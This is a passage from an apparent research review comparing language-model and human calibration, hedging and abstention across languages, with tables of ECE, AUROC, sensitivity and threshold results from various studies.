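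A language with little text will tend to have more facts that appear only once or not at all. How far the result applies to that language depends on whether the model can use facts it learned in another. A birthday mentioned once in Yoruba but thousands of times in English counts as rare only if the model can't use the English text when it answers in Yoruba.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why calibration tends to be good at the end of the main training phase. If a model's probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them down would reduce its loss, and training tends to find such easy improvements. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the training stage that uses rewards, and less so afterwards. But the main phase reduces loss across the whole training text, and bad calibration in a language that makes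 up a tiny part of that text adds little to the total. Their argument therefore gives less reason to expect good calibration in such a language.

The incentive to guess is real, but a developer can resist it. Claude Mythos Preview responded that it was unsure on more than half of the questions in Anthropic's multilingual test, which would lower its score under the usual scoring. The incentive also concerns whether a model answers, and it can't explain the overconfidence that Huang and colleagues measured, because instruction tuning by imitation involves no test score.

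### How people learn to be less sure

Students bluff in exams for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people learn the value of admitting doubt through hard experience outside exams, where someone who makes up birthdays is soon embarrassed. Polyanskaya and Ordin argue that people need experience of a task to learn the consequences of their mistakes and how far to trust their own judgement. A person who has used a language only at home has had fewer chances to find out, in that language, whether their beliefs about subjects such as chemistry or tax law are correct.

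*Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* cites evidence that people monitor themselves better after training in predicting their performance and comparing their predictions with the results.

Listeners don't always correct overconfidence. Polyanskaya and Ordin note that people give more weight to statements made with more confidence, including those of witnesses in court. Training can reward confidence in language models in a similar way, because developers often train them on people's ratings of their replies. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

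#### The language of instruction

The closest evidence on experience in a particular language comes from schools. Ordin and Polyanskaya (2025) compared Danish–German bilinguals who had been taught in their minority language (Danish in Germany or German in Denmark) with others who had not. Studying the language only as a subject did not count as being taught in it. They report that those taught in the minority language had better metacognition in language tasks, although the groups did not differ in IQ, background or proficiency.

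*Bilinguals' metacognition is affected by the language used as a medium of education* (Weise, 2025), an article from the researchers' laboratory, adds that the benefit depends on knowing the language well enough to follow lessons. The researchers suggest that schools could occasionally change the language used for each subject, instead of always teaching, for example, history in one language and science in the other.

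People often find out at school that they were wrong, so the result is consistent with the idea that feedback improves self-knowledge. But the study did not measure feedback, and lessons in a language also bring reading, formal vocabulary and practice in switching between languages, any of which could be responsible. The researchers did not assign pupils to schools, and families who choose a minority-language school may differ in ways that the matching missed. The tasks also used a made-up language, not Danish or German.

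### Missing feedback as a shared cause

People may misjudge what they know in a weaker language because they lack feedback in it, though nobody has isolated this cause. Lack of feedback explains the model results less well. Gemma2-2B's calibration got just as bad in English as in Yoruba, which should not have happened if a lack of Yoruba examples had caused its overconfidence in Yoruba.

Feedback in the dominant language can also improve calibration in other languages. When Du and colleagues trained Gemma 4 only on English questions with marked answers, its average ECE outside English fell from 17.1% to 10.0%. For Qwen3.8, adding questions in other languages was no better than training on English alone at stopping overconfidence from growing outside English. Instruction tuning by imitation provides little feedback on mistakes in any language, which is probably a bigger problem than the absence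 of Yoruba or Tamil. Marked answers in the weaker language are still useful, because training in English can't correct a model for making more mistakes in Tamil than in English.

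## Stating uncertainty in different languages

Chatbot users seldom see the probabilities that training raises or lowers, so they have to use a phrase such as "It's probably Canberra" or a figure such as "90% confident" to decide whether to trust an answer. Such a statement can mislead them for three reasons. The model's internal signal may fail to mark the answer as doubtful. The signal may be good, but the model may express it badly, or the reader may misinterpret a statement that matches it.

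The table gives an imaginary example of each. In every row, the reader ends up 80% confident in answers that are right only half the time.

| Problem | Answers that are right | Inner confidence | What the phrase conveys to most readers | What this reader takes from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor signal | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Poor wording | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Different reading | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

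Readers can't tell these cases apart, and neither can researchers who only check how often a model is wrong when it sounds sure. To distinguish the cases, researchers also have to measure the model's internal confidence and ask native speakers what the phrases mean to them.

### Four measures of confidence in seven languages

Terranova and colleagues gave 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 1,000 four-option exam questions in each of seven languages: English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. The best-calibrated measure of confidence was the probability a model assigned to its chosen letter, followed by agreement among ten samples, hedges and stated percentages.

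The models tended to give round percentages such as 25, 50 and 75. They also sometimes gave a confidence below 25% for the option they had chosen, even though a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time.

Asking for a hedge also made the letter probabilities less well calibrated. Their average ECE was 11% when models gave only a letter, and 28% when the prompt included five worked examples with hedges and asked for a hedge in the answer. Poor wording therefore can't account for the whole loss of calibration. The examples may have contributed, because they showed models how to write a hedge but not when. One example gave the correct answer to an easy question about allergy treatment with "very little confidence".

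Averaged over models and methods, ECE was significantly lower in English than in every other language except French. Accuracy explained a further 13% of the variation in ECE beyond what language, model and method explained, but language still had a significant effect even after accounting for accuracy. The effect of language was clear for hedges that models wrote without worked examples, while errors in stated percentages depended more on accuracy. For AUROC, accuracy made almost no difference and the effect of language was weaker.

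#### From a hedge to a probability

To score hedges, Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of confidence, and selected 80 answers in each language. Between seven and ten native speakers per language estimated the model's confidence in each answer by marking the lowest and highest chance of it being right. The instructions gave the example "I am quite sure the answer is A", marked at 60% and 90%.

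The researchers then fitted a Beta distribution to each phrase. This is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β, which they chose to maximise

Σᵢ log [F(uᵢ) − F(lᵢ)]

Here lᵢ and uᵢ are reader i's lowest and highest marks, and F(x) is the share of the curve's area below x. The best curve puts as much of its area as possible between each reader's marks. When a model writes a new hedge, a program finds the seven most similar phrases that readers have marked and combines their values, giving the closest phrases the most weight. In tests, the centre of the predicted curve was off by 7.5 points on average.

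With this method, ECE counts a hedge's vagueness as error, because the program spreads each hedged answer over several confidence bins in proportion to the curve. Suppose a model always writes the same phrase, readers place it around 70%, and 70% of the answers are right. ECE is still above zero, because the part of the curve near 50% counts as underconfidence and the part near 90% as overconfidence. Even so, hedges came out better calibrated than stated percentages.

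It also makes the result depend on how native speakers read the phrases. If Italian readers take a weak phrase to be fairly confident, a model that attaches it to wrong answers will look more overconfident in Italian. The effect of language on hedges may therefore come partly from readers. Letter probabilities don't depend on readers, but they also differed between languages, by smaller but consistent amounts.

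### Answers without options

The ranking changed when models had to write their own answers. Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options from 500 questions per language, gave the questions to five models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used Gemini 3.5 Flash to grade the responses.

| Measure of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 53.7% | 55.4% | 27.7% |
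| Hedges | 49.0% | 56.4% | 25.1% |

Hedges had a lower ECE than token probabilities, but they separated right answers from wrong ones hardly any better, and both measures were nearly useless. A model that gave every answer 25% confidence would have had an ECE close to zero, even though its confidence could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, average confidence was about 81% by token probability and 74% by hedge. Terranova and colleagues attribute the failure of token probabilities to fluency.

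The questions may also be part of the cause. An exam question that begins "Which of the following" often makes no sense without its options. Token probabilities worked much better when Llama 3.1 8B gave free-text answers to the exam questions that Kyriakou and colleagues selected. The reversal shows that letter probabilities poorly predict how a model will perform in conversation, but it is weak evidence that hedges are a good alternative.

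### Whether a model's words follow its own confidence

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 80% confident, anyone who knew its habits could interpret the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They measured inner confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting those that contradicted it:

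inner confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / all extra answers)

They averaged a model's inner confidence over all the sentences in which it used a phrase, then checked how well the average predicted its inner confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 11 points on questions from the same set and by 26 points on questions from other sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 8 and 12 points.

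Most models' phrases fell in a similar order of confidence from one set to another, but largely because the models were most confident when they didn't hedge at all. In Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the orders was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. Whether a model hedged was a much better indication of its confidence than which hedge it used.

This is the most direct evidence of poor wording, because it depends on neither the reader nor the right answer. It doesn't compare languages, but in several models, the internal confidence behind a given phrase tended to be lower on question sets where the model was less accurate. If the same happens across languages, a model would be less confident when it used "probably" in Tamil than in English, and a reader who had learned how it uses the word in English would trust the Tamil answer too much.

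### Japanese hedges and Mandarin certainty

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) compared how three models from 2024 expressed certainty and uncertainty on 7,494 exam questions in each of English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, half with hedges and half with strengtheners. These phrases came from people recruited online. People who described themselves as highly proficient in the language then sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

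| Language | All answers that were wrong | Wrong among answers with a strong phrase | Answers with a usable phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 11% | 29% |
| French | 24% | 16% | 89% |
| German | 22% | 15% | 55% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 77% |
| Mandarin | 24% | 18% | 23% |

GPT-4o's answers with a strong phrase had an error rate 7 points higher in Mandarin than in English, but its overall error rate was also 5 points higher in Mandarin. In every language, answers with a strong phrase had an error rate 6 to 8 points below the overall rate, so the phrase was about equally informative. Most of the extra errors in Mandarin answers with a strong phrase seem to come from lower accuracy that the wording did not reflect, rather than from a worse choice of words. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o added a usable phrase to fewer than a third of its answers in English and Mandarin, and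 those answers may not have been typical.

In the two Llama 3.1 models, a confident phrase was almost no guide to whether an answer was correct, in any language. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model was wrong on 77% of German questions overall and on 77% of those it answered with a confident phrase.

#### Doubt or habit

GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same in Japanese (77%) and Mandarin (76%), but it sounded much more confident in Mandarin. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak, while in Mandarin 80% were strong, compared with 53% in German and 42% in English. It was most accurate in English and least accurate in Mandarin, the language in which it sounded most confident.

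These differences broadly match what linguists have found in human speech and writing. Japanese speakers often soften a statement by default, while German and Mandarin speakers use more words that strengthen a claim. GPT-4o seems to have followed each language's habits, which it could have learned from its training text or picked up from phrases in the prompt.

Part of the difference also comes from how people sorted the phrases. One of GPT-4o's most common replies in Japanese means "I think it is X". Japanese speakers classed this phrase as weak, while German and French speakers classed the equivalents in their languages as moderate. A model that wrote "I think" equally often in all three languages would therefore appear to hedge more in Japanese.

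How much GPT-4o hedged depended mainly on the language it was writing in, but within each language a confident phrase was still a modest sign that the answer was right. If a user asks the same question in Japanese and Mandarin and the Japanese answer is more hedged, it is not necessarily more likely to be wrong. Comparing two answers in the same language makes more sense, although it would not have helped with the Llama models.

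### What readers take from a phrase

In *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?*, Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison (2022) asked 50 native speakers of each of five languages to imagine a prize draw and colour tiles on a grid of 100 to match a phrase describing their chance of winning. Mandarin speakers coloured 22 fewer tiles on average for 可能 (*kěnéng*) than English speakers did for "probable", and German speakers coloured 26 fewer for *möglich* than English speakers did for "likely".

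Much of this is a translation problem. *Möglich* usually means "possible", and all three Mandarin translators agreed on only one of the 18 phrases. "Highly likely" and the German *sehr wahrscheinlich* are a fairer comparison because they match almost word for word. For this pair, German speakers coloured 11 more tiles than English speakers. Speakers of the five languages agreed much more closely on some other phrases, including "almost certain" and "chances about even".

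The native speakers in the study by Terranova and colleagues also differed. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the weakest phrases higher probabilities than speakers of other languages did, and Japanese speakers gave the strongest phrases lower probabilities. GPT-5 mini wrote separate phrases in each language, so the phrases themselves may have differed in strength. The researchers also left out anyone who gave a strong phrase a minimum below 40% or a weak phrase a maximum above 60%. This removes careless answers but could also remove people who really read the phrases that way.

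Language models can also interpret the same phrase differently in two languages. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked older models what probability various phrases conveyed. GPT-4's typical estimate for "highly likely" differed by 10 percentage points between English and Chinese, and its estimate for "we doubt" differed by 40. The usual Chinese word for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which may explain the larger difference.

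#### When bilinguals rely on an answer

Knowing how someone interprets a phrase isn't enough to predict what they will do, so Rathi and colleagues tested how bilinguals act on such phrases. They recruited 45 people for each of three language pairs (English with French, German or Japanese). Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, along with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely…". They chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. They never saw the answer itself, so they had only the wording to guide them.

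The English–Japanese bilinguals relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues conclude that people discount hedges in a language where hedging is normal. But the same bilinguals also relied more on answers with moderate and strong phrases in Japanese, so they may have been more willing to accept Japanese answers whatever level of certainty the answers expressed. English–German bilinguals relied less on answers with strong phrases in German than in English.

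Readers may be sensible to discount a hedge if the model writes it from habit. If they looked up every answer that began with "I think" in Japanese, they would check many that were right. But readers who discount these hedges risk ignoring the ones that do reflect doubt.

Rathi and colleagues estimated that danger for answers with strong phrases by multiplying the share that people relied on by the share that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gave 66% × 11% = 7.5% in English and 79% × 15% = 11.7% in Japanese. The estimate assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, and it takes reliance from geography questions and errors from exam questions. It also covers only answers with a strong phrase. People relied even more on answers with no phrase, which models usually give unless asked to express confidence.

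Some evidence suggests that Japanese and English speakers interpret expressions of doubt in much the same way. Filipovic, Brown and Engelhardt (2023), in *Evidential meanings in native and learner Japanese and English*, found that most people judged a speaker to be less certain when the speaker used Japanese expressions showing where information came from or English expressions of uncertainty, and that judgements were similar in the two languages. A person can notice that a speaker sounds unsure and still accept the answer, so this finding is compatible with the reliance experiment.

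### People who hedge in a second language

People using a second language may know they are unsure but lack the phrases to show how unsure. In *Uncertainty Markers in Spoken Learner Discourse*, Huschová (2025) analysed 114 discussions in English between Czech university students. "Think", "maybe" and "would" made up 69% of their 640 expressions of uncertainty, and "I think" alone made up 46%. In an earlier study of American conversation, "I think" was also the most common such expression, but it made up only 11.5%. The two studies may have counted differently, and Huschová had no native speakers for a direct comparison.

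In these discussions, students used "I think" to soften a disagreement or take a turn as well as to show doubt. Huschová set aside another 267 cases in which it introduced a firm opinion, and found that some cases could be read either way. A listener who took every "I think" as a sign of doubt would often be wrong.

Studies disagree on whether second-language speakers hedge too little or too much. *Epistemic Markers in NS and NNS Academic Writing* (2018) reviews findings that their written English often seems too direct. But *A contrastive study of hedging in English and Chinese academic spoken discourse* found that academics who used English as a shared second language hedged more often than native speakers of English or Mandarin, though with less variety. The setting probably matters. *Epistemic stance in spoken L2 English* (Gablasova, Brezina and colleagues, 2017) found, in recordings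 of 132 advanced speakers, that how they expressed certainty or doubt varied with the task, most of all between presentations and conversations.

Habits from a first language can carry over into a second too. Czech students sometimes put the English word "maybe" in the middle of a sentence, where its Czech equivalent often goes. Alonso Alonso (2019), in *A multicompetence perspective of hedging in second language academic writing*, also found signs that Spanish influenced how learners hedged in English.

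None of these studies asked the speakers how sure they were, so they can't show whether a student who writes too directly in English is overconfident or just doesn't know how to soften the claim. The experiments on reading avoided this problem by having people rate their confidence with numbers or a coloured thermometer. To find out how well people's wording conveys their confidence, researchers could ask them for a private confidence rating and a spoken answer in each of their languages, then have native speakers judge how sure the answers sound.

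A model trained on large amounts of German or Japanese has probably learned enough phrases for expressing uncertainty. But people wrote many of the hedges in its training text out of politeness, so a model that imitates them can produce natural Japanese in which the hedges don't indicate which answers are doubtful.

### Languages without tested phrases

Terranova and colleagues studied seven languages, all of which have plenty of text, including the five that Rathi and colleagues studied. Both teams chose their languages partly because they could recruit people online to judge the phrases. Even in Hindi, only seven of the ten recruits passed the checks.

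In Yoruba or Khmer, a model may express uncertainty more like a second-language speaker, using a few stock phrases or hedges translated from English. Nobody seems to have measured this. Researchers could ask a model the same questions in English and Yoruba, count the different hedges it uses in each, and have Yoruba speakers rate how confident those hedges sound. Comparing the ratings with the model's internal confidence would show how much of the problem lies in the wording.

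## Declining to answer

When a model has low confidence in an answer, it can decline to give it instead of hedging. How often it declines depends on its readiness to decline and its sensitivity, which is how well it distinguishes questions it should answer from those it shouldn't. A model's readiness to decline can increase greatly without any improvement in its sensitivity.

### Sensitivity and readiness

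Suppose researchers give a model some questions that have answers and some that don't. Declining an unanswerable question counts as a hit, and declining an answerable one as a false alarm. Sensitivity is d′, calculated from these two rates with the same formula as for confidence. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when models decide to act, pairs d′ with a second measure, the criterion, which shows where a model sets its threshold:

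c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here, a higher c means that the model needs stronger evidence before it declines to answer. The table shows four imaginary models, each given 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 | 70% |
| B | 74% | 26% | 1.3 | 0.0 | 74% |
| C | 80% | 50% | 0.8 | −0.4 | 65% |
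| D | 74% | 10% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 82% |

Model B declines more often than A, but only because its threshold for declining is lower. C declines most often and is the worst at telling questions it can answer from those it can't. Only D has better self-knowledge than A. The last column can be misleading, because it rises four points from A to B although their sensitivity is the same.

New versions of real models can differ in d′, in c, or in both. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested models as agents on tasks they should carry out and tasks they should decline. Between two generations of DeepSeek, d′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32) while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was more inclined to act but little better at telling the two kinds of task apart. GPT-5.5 was also more inclined to act than GPT-5.4, but its d′ was higher too (1.78 compared with 1.37). The drop in abstention from Claude Mythos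 5 to Mythos 5.1 looks more like DeepSeek's change, since Anthropic reports a net score for the newer model within the margin of error of the old one.

Knowing more facts doesn't make a model better at declining. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 ranked first of all the models tested on factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often a model answers wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of questions acceptably, but Llama answered 30.0% wrongly and Gemma 58.7%. Llama therefore declined about 31% and Gemma under 3%. If the two models knew the same amount, Llama declined only questions it would have got wrong. But Llama may have known more than Gemma and declined some questions it could have answered, and we can't tell which from these figures.

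Researchers can also directly change how readily a model declines to answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in models' internal states that the researchers found using question-answering tests. Strengthening it made the models more likely to decline in general. Abstention on ambiguous, subjective and fast-changing questions rose from 0–44% to 88–98%, and abstention on ordinary conversation openers rose from at most 14% to at least 64%. A Llama model that had previously answered "Hey man, what's up?" normally now replied that there was no earlier conversation or context.

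### Unsolvable problems in English, French and Greek

In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) tested six open models on 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions of them, in English, French and Greek. The unsolvable versions lack something essential or contain a contradiction. In one, a town has 1,000 residents, but "each of the 900 residents" owns a bag of sweets.

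The standard prompt told the models to solve the problem step by step. The alerted prompt told them to check whether the problem was solvable and to say so if it wasn't. Another language model then judged whether each response had treated the problem as solvable. Its judgements matched a person's on 93 of 100 responses.

Under the standard prompt, the two Qwen3 models declined about 25% of the time and the others rarely did. The alerted prompt made every model decline far more often. The researchers had trained a probe to detect from a model's internal states whether a problem was solvable, and some of the increase shows in how often the model's verdict on an unsolvable problem agreed with the probe's. Each cell gives the agreement under the standard prompt and then under the alerted one.

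| Model | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.1% → 76.2% | 25.3% → 79.1% | 28.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.4% → 77.3% | 53.2% → 81.5% | 53.5% → 83.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50.9% → 79.6% | 52.4% → 81.9% | 50.6% → 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% → 51.0% | 37.4% → 51.4% | 30.5% → 52.3% |
| French-Alpaca 8B | 33.0% → 43.4% | 30.8% → 55.8% | not tested |
| Llama-Krikri 8B | 37.5% → 41.3% | not tested | 27.3% → 55.6% |

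These figures measure how often the model and the probe agree, including when both wrongly treat a problem as solvable, so they are not abstention rates. Under the standard prompt, the Qwen3 models agreed with the probe on about half of the unsolvable problems but declined to answer only about a quarter, so at least about half of that agreement came from shared mistakes.

#### Models adapted to one language

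French-Alpaca and Llama-Krikri are versions of Llama 3.1 8B adapted to French and Greek. Under the alerted prompt, each model declined most often in the language it was adapted to. In that language, each correctly declined more of the unsolvable problems but also wrongly declined more of the solvable ones. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues conclude that the adaptation lowered the threshold for declining.

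Other results from the study support this. Llama-Krikri solved 14.7% of the solvable problems in Greek, hardly more than the original Llama's 14.4%. The probe also separated solvable from unsolvable problems less well in Greek than in English. Its AUROC was 7.9 points lower, the largest gap for any of the models. Llama-Krikri was therefore most ready to decline in the language where its internal signal was weaker. Its sensitivity (d′) may also have changed, since hits and false alarms can rise together when d′ stays the same, as from A to B in the imaginary example, or when it falls, as from A to C.

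#### Models trained on many languages

Gemma and the two Qwen3 models were exceptions to this pattern. With the alerted prompt, they correctly declined about as many unsolvable problems in each language but wrongly declined more solvable ones in French and Greek than in English, so their sensitivity was lower in those two languages. The probe's AUROC for these models was also about 3 to 4 points lower in Greek than in English.

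With the standard prompt, however, the Qwen3 models caught more unsolvable problems in Greek than in English and wrongly declined fewer solvable ones. Whether these models decline more sensibly in English therefore depends on which of the two prompts is used.

Some of the false alarms may reflect weak mathematics more than poor self-knowledge. Many of the problems come from competitions, and a model that fails to find a solution may answer that none exists. Qwen3 4B solved 52% of the solvable problems in English and 44% in Greek, so it had more opportunities to make this mistake in Greek. Counting false alarms only on problems that a model solves on other attempts would reduce this effect.

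### A hint that the question may be false

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether prompting can make a model express doubt that it otherwise doesn't. They gave two Qwen2.5 models questions with false premises, such as the one about Google releasing ChatGPT, with and without a hint that the premise might be false. The table shows the share of questions each model handled correctly.

| Language | 7B, no hint | 7B, hint | 72B, no hint | 72B, hint |
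|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.6% | 41.5% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| Chinese | 36.1% | 45.6% | 60.5% | 70.7% |
| Vietnamese | 19.7% | 44.2% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| Thai | 19.7% | 32.7% | 55.1% | 67.3% |
| Indonesian | 22.4% | 38.1% | 59.2% | 72.8% |
| Malay | 19.0% | 37.4% | 55.8% | 73.5% |
| Khmer | 8.2% | 11.6% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Lao | 0.7% | 2.0% | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The hint helped both models in every language, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of unused knowledge. But the hint partly gives away the answer, and every question in this test had a false premise, so a model that responded to the hint by objecting to everything would have scored 100%. The experiment needed a control that gave the models the same hint with questions whose premises were true. Suppose the 7B model objected to 5% of such questions in English without the hint and 10% with it. Its d′, which measures how well it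 distinguishes false premises from true ones, would then be about 1.1 in both cases, and the whole gain in English would come from a greater tendency to object.

The results for Lao suggest a different problem. Judging by the percentages, the 7B model appears to have handled one of 147 questions correctly without the hint and three with it. If it had recognised the false premises and only been reluctant to object, the hint should have helped more. It may not have understood the questions well enough, or it may have been unable to write a usable reply in Lao. The 72B model handled nearly a third correctly without the hint, so a more capable model avoids much of the difficulty.

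In a related test, *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about invented concepts. They made up an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but were wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Models can therefore make up a meaning for a concept whose existence they would doubt if asked directly. Models that declined more questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more about real ones, so some of the apparent differences in self-knowledge between models were probably differences in how readily they decline.

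### Feedback in related languages

A model should decline to answer when a question has no answer, and also when it has one that the model doesn't know. In the second case, researchers can judge the decision only if they find out what the model would have answered. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) had the model propose an answer first, and counted declining as correct if that answer was wrong.

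Seven existing methods for deciding when a model should decline to answer, most developed in English, were on average 8.4 percentage points less successful on Aya-13B in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. One method prompted the model to state its confidence as a number. In low-resource languages the model repeated the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question, which made the number useless for deciding which questions to decline.

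Their own method has three steps:

1. The model proposes an answer to the question.
2. It writes three paragraphs of feedback on whether that answer is correct, each in a different language related to that of the question.
3. It reads the feedback and decides whether the answer is true or false. If it decides "false", it declines.

The researchers chose the languages by averaging six measures of relatedness, which cover grammar, sounds, ancestry and geography. The table compares four ways of choosing languages, using exam questions in seven South Asian languages with little training text. The score is the share of decisions to answer or decline that were correct.

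| Language of the feedback | Aya-13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own language | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| English | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Three languages at random | 58.3% | 63.1% |
| Three related languages | 63.5% | 67.8% |

Feng and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 9.2%. GPT-4's score rose from 62.1% with the best earlier method to 67.8%, a gain of 5.7 percentage points, so the 9.2% isn't directly comparable with the 8.4 points that the older methods lost on Aya-13B. When Aya-13B wrote the feedback for GPT-4, the score rose again, to 71.5%, even though Aya-13B was the weaker model overall.

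The method worked best when the three pieces of feedback conflicted, and related languages produced more conflicts than the other choices. This fits the earlier evidence that disagreement between languages is a better sign of error than agreement is of truth. The benefit of conflicting feedback also helps explain why feedback in a single language worked less well, since the three pieces mostly repeated each other.

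The score depends on sensitivity, readiness and how often the proposed answers are right. A model that got 30% of questions right would score 70% by declining every one, which is more than Aya-13B averaged in the low-resource languages with any method. Some of the improvement may therefore come from declining more often in languages where the model is usually wrong. That would protect users from mistakes, but it wouldn't show that the model had become better at recognising them.

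Feng and colleagues also considered deciding in English whether to answer, then applying that decision in other languages. Of the questions that the model declined in at least one of three related languages, it declined 74.5% in at least two. For three unrelated languages, the figure was 48.1%. Even perfect decisions would differ somewhat between languages, because a model can know a fact in one language and not in another. Copying the English decision would therefore sometimes suppress a right answer or let a wrong one through.

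#### Deciding which feedback to trust

Feedback can also be wrong, and mistaken feedback can talk a model out of a correct decision. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, proposed a rule for when to ignore it. The model judges its proposed answer three times without feedback. It then writes three pieces of feedback in each related language and judges the answer again after each one. If s is the share of judgements that say "true", the method converts it into a probability:

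P(true) = eˢ / (eˢ + e¹⁻ˢ)

It then compares two distances:

direct effect = distance between the judgements without feedback and a coin toss

feedback effect = distance between the judgements with and without feedback

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. If the direct effect is at least as large as the feedback effect in every language, the method takes a majority vote of the judgements made without feedback. Otherwise it takes a majority vote of all the judgements made with feedback.

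A large feedback effect shows that feedback changed the model's judgements, but not that it improved them. The rule may also do very little when there are only three judgements with feedback and three without. Suppose all three judgements without feedback are "true", which gives a probability of 73%. If feedback turns one of them to "false", the probability drops to 58%. This 15-point change is smaller than the 23-point gap between 73% and 50%, so the method ignores the feedback, but the majority is "true" either way. If feedback turns two of them to "false", the probability drops to 42%, and the method uses the feedback. In every combination of clear "true" or "false" judgements, the method ignores feedback only when using it would lead to the same decision.

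The published results partly support this. Sun and colleagues compared their method with a simple vote on the feedback alone, using Aya-13B and ChatGPT. On common-sense questions, the two methods scored the same with both models in all four low-resource languages. On exam questions, the full method averaged about 2 points higher across all eight languages, perhaps because some judgements were unclear.

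*CausalAbstain* improved on the method of Feng and colleagues, raising GPT-4o's score in low-resource languages from 66.0% to 68.7% on the exam questions and from 69.2% to 71.6% on common sense. It scored best in four of the six combinations of model and test.

### Newer models on medical questions

*HealMed* (2026) reports how often more recent models refused to answer open-ended medical questions in nine languages, using translations checked by medical experts. The older GPT-4o refused none of the 400 questions in English, but 1.5% of them in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash refused at most one of the 400 questions in any language, and none in Swahili or Zulu.

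For the two newer models with published scores, the low refusal rate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu is less alarming because their answers were about as good there as in languages with more text. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.35 in those three languages and 4.31 in the others, while Gemini-3-Flash averaged 3.93 in both groups.

The test can't measure how sensitive the models were to their own mistakes, because it counted only complete refusals and didn't compare them with the answers the models would have given. The companies' safety rules may also have caused some refusals. There seem to be no public figures for the strongest closed models that separate correct from mistaken refusals by language.

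### Acting on doubt in people

People who doubt an answer can reconsider it, go back to the material or ask someone. They may do none of these things, even when the doubt is justified, because they are short of time, don't want to look ignorant or think a guess might be right. Asking for help in a second language also means having to phrase the question in it. A student could therefore be more doubtful in a second language than in their first and still be less likely to ask.

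Buehler and colleagues let schoolchildren write a question mark instead of an answer. Non-native speakers did this for about 24% of the reading questions they failed to answer correctly, and native speakers for 27%, so the two groups were about equally ready to decline when they couldn't get a question right. The instruction to attempt every question may have kept both figures low, much as the models rarely called a problem unsolvable until the prompt included that option.

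Adults can also notice a difficulty but be unable to act on it, like the Spanish students who had a fixed time for each English text. People in the moral dilemma experiments could reverse a decision that had felt wrong, but neither group could skip a question or ask for help. An experiment could have participants rate their confidence and then let them skip the question or ask for help, in both languages. This could show whether people with a weaker second language fail to notice their doubt or notice it and answer anyway.

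## Using a model's confidence in another language

An application can accept a model's answer when the model's confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a person. Du and colleagues tested whether a threshold chosen in English still works in other languages. For each of their 25 models, they found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then applied it to the same questions in translation. The table shows their averages for English and Tamil as outcomes per 1,000 requests.

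| Language and threshold | Accepted | Accepted but wrong | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, English threshold | 850 | 43 | 150 |
| Tamil, English threshold | 800 | 80 | 200 |
| Tamil, threshold for 95% accuracy in Tamil | 600 | 30 | 400 |

With the English threshold, Tamil speakers get nearly twice as many wrong answers. The application's operator might not notice, because the number of accepted answers falls only slightly.

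A stricter threshold brings accuracy back to 95% but sends another 200 requests to a person. Only 50 of those 200 answers were wrong, so the person checks three right answers for every mistake they catch. Some of this extra work would be needed even if the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones as well in Tamil as in English, because there are more wrong Tamil answers to remove. But it also separated them less well in Tamil, with an AUROC about 4 points lower.

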